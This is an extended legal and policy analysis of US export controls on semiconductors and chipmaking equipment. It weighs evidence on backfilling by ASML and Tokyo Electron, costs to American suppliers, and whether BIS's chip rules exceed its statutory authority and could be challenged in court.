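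Chinese toolmakers are a smaller but growing source of supply. Their share of their home market rose from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023, mostly outside lithography. A 2015 state plan called for a Chinese immersion lithography machine by 2025. As of October 2025, no Chinese company had a commercially viable one, although SMIC was reportedly testing a prototype.

### What the toolmakers sold

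The best evidence on backfilling comes from the five toolmakers' own sales figures. The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained them for financial years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. It separated out sales to Chinese companies that, at the time of sale, were on the Entity List, a Pentagon list of companies with military links, or a Treasury list that restricts investment. The committee did not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law.

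Between 2022 and 2024, the three American companies' combined sales to listed customers fell by 56 percent, or about $1 billion, to $786 million. Over the same period, ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to such customers more than tripled, to $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion respectively.

These figures overstate the scale of backfilling. ASML accounts for about 70 percent of the foreign companies' total, but it has no American competitor in its main business, lithography machines, so American companies lost no orders when Chinese factories bought them. Tokyo Electron competes with all three American firms, so its $1.23 billion is a better estimate of the most that backfilling could have been.

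The US government also kept adding companies to its lists, including the memory chipmaker YMTC in December 2022. A foreign toolmaker that kept supplying YMTC would therefore have recorded a rise in sales to listed customers without winning any new orders. The fall in American sales to listed customers is more convincing, because the longer lists should have raised those sales too.

Some of the lost American sales went to other Chinese customers. Lam's sales to companies already on a list fell by about $900 million from 2023 to 2024. But its sales to all companies the US had listed by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion, which suggests that new buyers were taking over the work of the old ones. This resembles the problem of front companies, and it would have existed even if Japan and the Netherlands had copied the American lists name by name.

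BIS also permitted many sales to listed companies. Two toolmakers submitted 262 licence applications for SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024, and BIS approved 149 of them, probably for less advanced equipment. Because BIS licensed these shipments, they are not evidence that unilateral controls fail.

Lithography offers the clearest comparison between sales with a shared control and sales without one. After the Dutch government restricted ASML's best immersion machines in late 2023, Chinese orders for two of the newest models fell to zero. Chinese orders for an older model, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024 because most Chinese factories could still buy it. China's share of the immersion machines ASML sold rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024.

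Some of that rush was probably stockpiling by buyers who expected further controls. SMIC can use the older machine to make chips as advanced as 7 nanometres, though less efficiently. The Dutch control stopped sales of the machines it covered, and Chinese buyers moved to the best machine it did not cover.

Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five companies in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. The committee, which wants countrywide bans, treats this as a sign of failure. But much of the equipment went to factories making older chips, which the controls were never meant to stop. The committee also acknowledges that China's capacity to make advanced processors has grown only modestly since 2020. The equipment controls seem to have slowed advanced production while Chinese industry as a whole kept expanding.

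### The cost to American companies

Industry groups argue that unilateral controls weaken the companies whose lead they are supposed to protect. In comments to BIS, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) noted that American chip companies make more than 80 percent of their sales abroad and made 35 percent of them in China in 2022. These sales fund research, and a unilateral control can shift the revenue to foreign rivals, who can spend it on their own research.

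The association added that customers design out even uncontrolled American parts because they fear later controls. It also argued that controls help Chinese newcomers more when they extend to ordinary machines. If the rules keep US firms out of the market for only the most advanced machines, a newcomer has to start with the hardest engineering and few customers. Extending the rules to ordinary machines gives it a large, easier market in which to earn money and learn.

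The association's main evidence was that Chinese toolmakers won 47 percent of Chinese factories' equipment tenders between January and August 2023. This is much higher than their 14 percent share of the home market that year, perhaps because tenders cover only some purchases and Chinese firms tend to win the smaller ones. Both figures are consistent with rapid growth, but they don't show how much of it the controls caused, since China had been funding its own equipment industry since at least 2014.

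*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, measured part of the cost by examining what happens to American suppliers when BIS puts one of their Chinese customers on a restricted list. It compared these suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before the listing to three years after. Both groups sold to China, so tariffs and general tension between the two countries are unlikely to explain the differences between them.

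The affected suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5 percent more than overall market movements would have predicted, a loss of $857 million for the average company and $130 billion for all 156. Their revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent relative to the comparison group. They also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, and in three years they did not make up the loss with new customers at home or in friendly countries. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, a later paper by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, found that mutual funds holding such companies' shares earned lower returns.

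These losses are large, but most of them would occur under any control. An American company that may not sell to Huawei loses Huawei's business whether or not Japan imposes the same rule. Acting alone does additional harm when the customer buys the same thing from someone else. Crosignani and colleagues also have some evidence of this. The listed Chinese companies took on new Chinese suppliers, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Their existing suppliers outside the United States also earned more revenue, especially those in countries allied with it.

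Allied governments could have adopted the same control and prevented their own companies from replacing US suppliers, but they could not have prevented Chinese companies from doing so. Shared controls might even speed up the search for Chinese suppliers, since the listed companies would have no other source.

The study has little bearing on the October 2022 rule itself, because its company accounts end in 2022, it covers many industries, and it examines restrictions on named customers rather than on types of chips and machines. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in capital spending. They did not measure research spending, so they did not test the industry's claim that lost sales in China lead to less innovation.

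The toolmakers' later results are a reason for caution about the size of the damage. Figures collected by the House Select Committee on the CCP imply that Lam's total sales in China grew despite the controls, from about $4.4 billion in 2023 to $6.3 billion in 2024. Lam might have sold still more without them.

Some executives have also played down the long-term loss. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that if China were shut out of growth altogether, "the fabs would be built somewhere else". KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, made a similar point about customers moving their investment. This argument works best when all suppliers refuse to sell. If only American companies refuse, the Chinese factory can still open with Japanese machines, and the demand does not move to a country where American companies can compete for it.

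### How well Congress's finding has held up

The usual reply to the industry is that unilateral controls work where American companies dominate. Even Wolf, who thinks such controls usually fail eventually, made an exception in January 2023 for "specific areas of dominance". AI chips are the obvious case, since four years after the first rule, Chinese companies still cannot buy large numbers of chips equivalent to Nvidia's best from any other supplier.

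The chip controls neither confirm nor refute the warning in section 4811(6) about items widely available from foreign sources, because AI chips were not widely available abroad in 2022 and the best ones still are not in 2026. They do show that the warning is a poor guide to a technology with one dominant supplier.

The finding holds up well for equipment, at least where a foreign company makes a competing machine. American sales to listed factories fell while Tokyo Electron continued to supply them, and sales of ASML's best immersion machines stopped only when the Dutch government acted. Machines that only American companies make are an exception, for the same reason AI chips are.

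The October 2022 rule may also deserve some credit for the allied controls, if Estevez was right that the allies wanted to see the United States act first. But during the wait for those controls, China's share of ASML's immersion machines rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 45 percent in 2023. Moving first was still reasonable for equipment, provided that the allies followed before their own companies began supplying what American companies no longer could.

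The answer for chips could change. More Chinese memory would help Huawei, although Epoch AI does not expect it to close the gap in production. Huawei also plans to stack layers of circuitry, and hopes to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031 using the lithography machines it already has access to. Somala and Bye expect stacking to reach Huawei's AI chips only in 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to adopt it. If stacking works well, controls on lithography will matter less, and American chips will face the kind of competition that American etching machines faced in 2014.

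## Whether the chip controls break the Act

The evidence on how well the controls work does not settle whether BIS had the power to impose them. The strongest argument that it lacked the power begins with paragraph (11) of the Act's policy statement and has four steps:

1. BIS may use its authority under the Act "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in paragraphs (1) to (10).
2. Those objectives include coordinating controls with other countries and limiting the controls that the United States imposes alone.
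3. The chip rules do not further those two objectives.
4. The chip rules therefore exceed the authority that Congress granted.

No court is known to have ruled on this argument. The closest published version is *Out of Control* (Teter 2026), a comment in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*. Teter relies on paragraphs (3) and (6) to argue that BIS may have exceeded its authority under the Act with its foreign direct product rules for companies on the Entity List. Teter does not make the same argument about the rule for AI chips, which covers only products that BIS has identified as sensitive.

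### Whether one rule can further every objective

A literal reading of paragraph (11) would rule out almost every control, partly because some of the objectives conflict. Keeping Nvidia's best chips out of China may preserve American military superiority, an objective in paragraph (2)(B), but it also loses Nvidia customers, which works against the objective in paragraph (3) of keeping American firms competitive. Yet section 4812(a) requires the President to control exports "in order to carry out" the same ten paragraphs.

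The words "in furtherance of" could describe what officials intend rather than what a rule achieves. Officials could then comply by choosing the version of a control that does the least commercial damage, even if it costs American firms money. Paragraph (11) would still forbid a rule that officials adopted for a purpose outside the list, such as raising revenue, but it would not make a control unlawful merely because no other country has joined it.

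### Whether "should" creates a limit

The ten paragraphs do call for coordination and restraint, but in sentences that use "should". A challenger could reply that paragraph (11) turns these recommendations into conditions on BIS's power, because it allows BIS to act "only" in furtherance of the objectives in those paragraphs.

But the condition cannot be stricter than the recommendation it is based on. Congress recommended limiting unilateral controls to the protection of specific interests. BIS can follow that recommendation by identifying such an interest and fitting the rule to it, even if no ally joins.

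Congress used firmer language elsewhere in the Act. Under section 4815(c), "no fee may be charged" in connection with an export licence application. Dong (2026) argues in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that this makes the government's 25 percent share of Nvidia's H200 sales illegal. The government collects the money as an import duty when the chips pass through the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan to China, so it can argue that it charges nothing for the licence. Dong answers that the duty is in practice the price of the licence.

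Whoever is right, a judge could decide whether the payment violated the prohibition, whereas the phrase "should be limited" provides no such test. Even if Dong's argument succeeded, the licence requirement would remain in place, because the argument concerns only what the government charged for relaxing the control.

### Whether BIS named specific interests

In October 2022 BIS warned that China could use advanced chips to design weapons, modernise its armed forces and carry out surveillance that abuses human rights. Each concern matches a purpose listed in paragraph (2) and is more specific than "national security", although none identifies a particular weapon or laboratory.

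Teter suggests a workable test. A unilateral control is specific enough if it targets a narrow list of dangerous organisations or a discrete list of dangerous products. The AI chip control passes because it applies to processors above a published threshold, but the Entity List rules can cover almost anything that contains a chip, including, in Teter's example, a French robot vacuum cleaner on its way to Inspur, a Chinese computer maker.

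The October 2022 package included a rule of this broad kind, but it covered only 28 Chinese organisations. Teter objects mainly to the list's later growth, first to hundreds of companies and then, under the suspended affiliates rule, to tens of thousands.

A challenger would also quote Jake Sullivan's aim of keeping "as large of a lead as possible", which sounds like a general interest in staying ahead. But Sullivan said this in a speech about the administration's policy, and BIS gave military reasons in the rule itself. A lead in computing may also help preserve military superiority, one of the Act's listed purposes.

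The later bargains are more damaging. Washington suspended the affiliates rule in return for Chinese concessions on rare earths, and Teter infers that officials did not really think the rule was necessary for security. The same reasoning applies to the H200, because a chip that helps China design weapons is no less dangerous when the US Treasury receives a quarter of the price.

This inference has limits. Rare earths go into missiles and fighter aircraft, so the Chinese concession had some security value. Decisions made in 2025 are also poor evidence of what BIS intended in 2022. But the 2025 decisions do suggest that commercial aims have since influenced how the government uses the controls, and a court that read paragraph (11) as a limit on purpose would have to weigh that.

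### Whether the talks with allies were enough

The government plainly met its duty under section 4812(b)(3) to seek cooperation on chipmaking equipment. It negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan, and both adopted controls. There is less evidence that it met the duty for AI chips. BIS said in 2023 that it had been discussing its controls with allies, but none has adopted a matching control on chips. However, the duty is only to "seek" cooperation, and Congress added "to the extent possible".

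The clause also requires the President to seek the cooperation of "multilateral organizations", according to the U.S. Code. BIS wrote in 2023 that it would submit the new entries to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but there is no public record that the United States did so. If it never did, this is the clearest failure to do what the Act requires.

Even if the United States failed to seek multilateral controls as the Act requires, that failure would be an awkward basis for cancelling the chip rules. The obvious remedy would be a court order to seek them, and judges are reluctant to supervise diplomacy. Russia could then veto a US proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and the United States would have complied with the order without changing its rules.

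### Whether a departure from policy means a lack of power

A chip rule that served some of the objectives badly, or went against Congress's advice, could still be within BIS's power to issue. That power comes from section 4812(a), under which the President controls exports of "items subject to the jurisdiction of the United States".

Teter reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. The Act refers to American jurisdiction without expanding it, and since the Supreme Court's 1804 *Charming Betsy* decision, judges have avoided reading unclear statutes in ways that break international law. International law allows a country to regulate foreigners abroad to protect its security. Teter argues that the Act should therefore not be read to authorise controls on foreign goods without a genuine security reason.

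That argument has force against a rule that blocks a vacuum cleaner, but much less against one that blocks an AI processor, which has real military uses. The four-step argument is weaker still, because it works only if paragraph (11) forbids nearly every control that the rest of the Act tells the President to impose.

### Why a court may never decide

Most challenges to federal rules rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 law that requires agencies to follow set procedures and lets people harmed by their decisions sue. It also lets courts set aside a rule if the agency ignored important evidence, explained its decision badly or misread a statute.

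Under the U.S. Code, section 4821(a) exempts BIS from both parts of the APA, with two exceptions for penalties. A chip company therefore cannot use the APA to argue that BIS failed to give "full consideration" to the economy. BIS also does not have to invite comments before issuing a rule, unless another provision such as section 1758 requires it. According to the Code, the 1979 Act contained a similar exemption but added a statement, absent from section 4821, that Congress wanted BIS to publish rules for comment first where practicable.

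Under the exceptions, a company that BIS has fined can challenge the fine in court, and might argue in its defence that the rule was invalid. Few companies would deliberately break a rule to get that chance, because the penalties can be large. Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, agreed to pay nearly $300 million for selling drives to Huawei in breach of the foreign direct product rule.

That leaves a claim that an agency acted "ultra vires", or beyond its powers. Courts allowed such claims before the APA existed, and still do where Congress has ruled out review under the APA without barring all review. The modern test comes from *Leedom v. Kyne*, a 1958 Supreme Court case about a labour board that had done what its statute specifically forbade.

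### The two 2022 decisions

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit applied that test to the 2018 Act twice in July 2022. One case, *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), concerned fines for carrying packages without the required licences. FedEx had paid $370,000 and $500,000 in two settlements. It then sued, arguing that BIS could not punish a courier for aiding a violation the courier did not know about.

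FedEx asked the court to review BIS's reading of the Act almost as it would under the APA, because Congress had withdrawn only APA review. The court refused, holding that a challenger must show that the agency "plainly and openly crossed a congressionally drawn line in the sand", and that an ordinary legal mistake is not enough. FedEx lost because Congress had not required knowledge for civil penalties, an earlier case had upheld a similar reading, and judges owe the executive branch extra deference on national security.

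Eleven days later the same court, the D.C. Circuit, decided *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), a case about the Act's purposes. The Commerce Department had put Changji Esquel, a spinning mill in Xinjiang, on the Entity List in 2020 for using forced labour. The company denied the accusation and asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order suspending the listing while the case continued.

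The company had a respectable legal argument that the Secretary could not list anyone for abusing human rights. Section 4813(a)(2) requires the Secretary to list foreign persons who are a threat under paragraph (2)(A) of the policy statement, which covers weapons, terrorism, hostile military programs and attacks on infrastructure. Human rights appear separately, in paragraph (2)(D).

The court found authority for the listing in section 4813(a)(16), which lets the Secretary take "any other action as is necessary to carry out this subchapter" that the law does not otherwise prohibit. Protecting human rights is one of the Act's stated purposes, so listing an abuser helps carry out the Act. The court accepted that section 4813(a)(2) did not authorise the listing, but found that the section did not forbid it either. The company cited several standard rules of interpretation, such as the rule that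 a specific list excludes whatever it omits. The court replied that such rules can settle close questions but cannot produce a "clear and mandatory" prohibition. It refused the injunction because the company was unlikely to win. That ruling is less final than a judgment after full argument.

*Changji* helps BIS in two ways. Under the decision, the catch-all power could support a chip rule that fits none of the Act's more specific powers, provided the rule serves a listed purpose and violates no clear command. The court also upheld a restriction that served one purpose, and did not ask whether it furthered all ten paragraphs. The court did not mention or rule on paragraph (11), but its reasoning is hard to reconcile with the strict reading.

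A challenger can also use the case to argue that if one line of the policy statement can help give the Secretary a power, other lines should be able to restrict it. This argument would be fair under ordinary review. It probably fails in an ultra vires case because the challenger needs a clear prohibition, and an unclear clause is not one, even if it can help justify what the agency did.

Teter thinks the court misread the catch-all and that another court should reject its reading. If the Secretary may do anything that serves foreign policy and is not expressly illegal, the Act has almost no limits. It might then violate the nondelegation doctrine, which requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its use of delegated power. The Supreme Court rarely strikes down a statute on this ground. But the government's best reply would be that the policy statement supplies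 the principle, and it could hardly argue that while maintaining that the statement's advice on unilateral controls has no legal weight.

### Court decisions since 2022

Recent Supreme Court rulings have not made ultra vires claims easier to win. In 2024 the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes, but it based that ruling on the APA, which does not apply here. It then rejected an ultra vires claim in *NRC v. Texas*, a dispute over a licence to store nuclear waste (U.S. Supreme Court, 2025). It adopted an earlier description of such claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate attempt that is unlikely to succeed. It also objected that the challengers had presented an ordinary argument about statutory authority as an ultra vires claim. The four-step argument against the chip rules is open to the same objection.

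Judges have struck down trade measures when the route to court was open and Congress had set a definite condition. Early in 2026 the Supreme Court ended the tariffs that President Trump had imposed under emergency powers, as Troutman Pepper Locke reported. In May the trade court ruled against the tariffs that replaced them. The statute behind the new tariffs required "large and serious" balance-of-payments deficits, and the court found that the President had not identified deficits of the kind Congress meant in 1974, according to International Trade Insights (2026). A company challenging the chip rules has neither an open route to court nor a definite statutory condition to rely on.

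The newest case under the Act concerns AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough, so it switched the models off for everyone. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington later that month. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports the company's claim that the order exceeded the government's authority under the 2018 Act. The models were available again from 1 July, which may leave the judge with little to decide, and no ruling is known as of early December.

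Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds the order's legal basis novel. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS lacks it. *Changji* weakens that inference, because the court gave no weight to a pending bill. This objection applies less to BIS's November 2026 rule on overseas data centres, because the rule requires a licence for the chips rather than for their use.

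The order also weakens one of BIS's justifications from 2022, that the section 1758 procedure was too slow for the chip rule. The Commerce Department based the order partly on the power to impose interim controls under that same section.

### Whether Congress has accepted the practice

The government could argue that Congress has seen the chip controls and left them alone. On 23 December 2022, eleven weeks after the first chip rule, Congress amended section 4812. The amendment extended the President's power over Americans who help foreign "military intelligence services" to those who help foreign "military, security, or intelligence services". BIS had just used another part of the same subsection to restrict Americans' work in Chinese chip factories.

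In April 2024 Congress wrote a foreign direct product rule of its own. The No Technology for Terror Act, reproduced in the U.S. Code, requires a licence to send Iran certain foreign goods made with American technology. It also covers goods from a foreign factory whose main equipment is a product of that technology. Congress took the definitions from BIS's regulations and referred to a list of items BIS had already drawn up, so it evidently saw nothing improper in this method of control.

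The reference to BIS's existing list makes it unlikely that Congress passed the statute because BIS lacked the power. The *Changji* court also reasoned, when it considered the unpassed bill on human rights, that a new law can settle a dispute about an existing power or require an agency to do what was previously optional.

But the Iran law is a narrow precedent. Congress exempted most food and medicine, let the Secretary waive the rule only after explaining why to four committees, and set the authority to expire after seven years. BIS's chip rules have no expiry date. Congress's approval of a limited rule against Iran, a heavily sanctioned country, is weak evidence about a worldwide rule for a product that allies also trade.

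The 2022 amendment is even weaker evidence. It added two words and two commas to section 4812 and has nothing to do with chips. It was part of a large defence act, which members could vote for without having any view of what BIS had done in October. Congress also fails to act for many reasons, including lack of time and disagreement about the remedy.

Courts sometimes give weight to congressional inaction. In *NRC v. Texas* the Supreme Court noted that Congress had passed a major law on nuclear waste in 1982 without disturbing the regulator's established practice of licensing private storage sites. That law dealt with the same subject, and the practice was decades old by the time of the case. Neither is true of the chip rules. In *Changji*, by contrast, the court called what happens in Congress after a law has passed an illegitimate guide to its meaning. If that principle prevents a company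 from using a later bill against BIS, it should also limit how much BIS can rely on Congress's later silence.

Better evidence comes from section 4826(a) of the 2018 Act, which kept existing export regulations in force. The *FedEx* court treated this as approval of how BIS had long interpreted them. The foreign direct product rule was almost sixty years old by then, so Congress can be taken to have accepted its basic method. BIS created the Huawei version in 2020 and the AI chip version in 2022, so Congress cannot have accepted those in 2018.

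### The oversight that remains

Courts can review little of what BIS does, so the main checks on it are political. Under section 4821(c), the President must notify one committee in each chamber before amending the export regulations and explain the purpose of the change. The committees cannot block the amendment, but they can question officials at hearings. The Act also requires an annual report to Congress on how the executive branch has carried it out. Congress controls BIS's budget and could forbid it to spend money enforcing a particular rule.

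The Congressional Review Act offers a more direct check. Agencies must send new rules to Congress, which can cancel them by a joint resolution. In 2026 the GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, decided that this law covered even the press release in which BIS announced the end of the AI diffusion rule. BIS therefore cannot avoid the law by changing its policy informally. But the President can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would normally need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to cancel a chip rule that the President supports.

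Freedom of information requests can expose some of BIS's reasoning. In October 2025 a federal judge found that BIS had not justified withholding documents about its decision to list the memory chipmaker YMTC (WorldECR, *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents*, 2025). Moloney (2025) proposes that the officials who decide on listings cite the provisions of the Act they rely on for each one. If BIS did the same for its chip rules, Congress could at least see which "specific" interest each rule was meant to protect.

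Congress could also amend the Act to constrain BIS, either by letting courts review its rules under the APA or by making the advice on unilateral controls binding. The MATCH Act, the legislation closest to passage in December 2026, would instead order BIS to extend American equipment controls to allies that miss a deadline, which would remove most of the doubt about the agency's power to do so.
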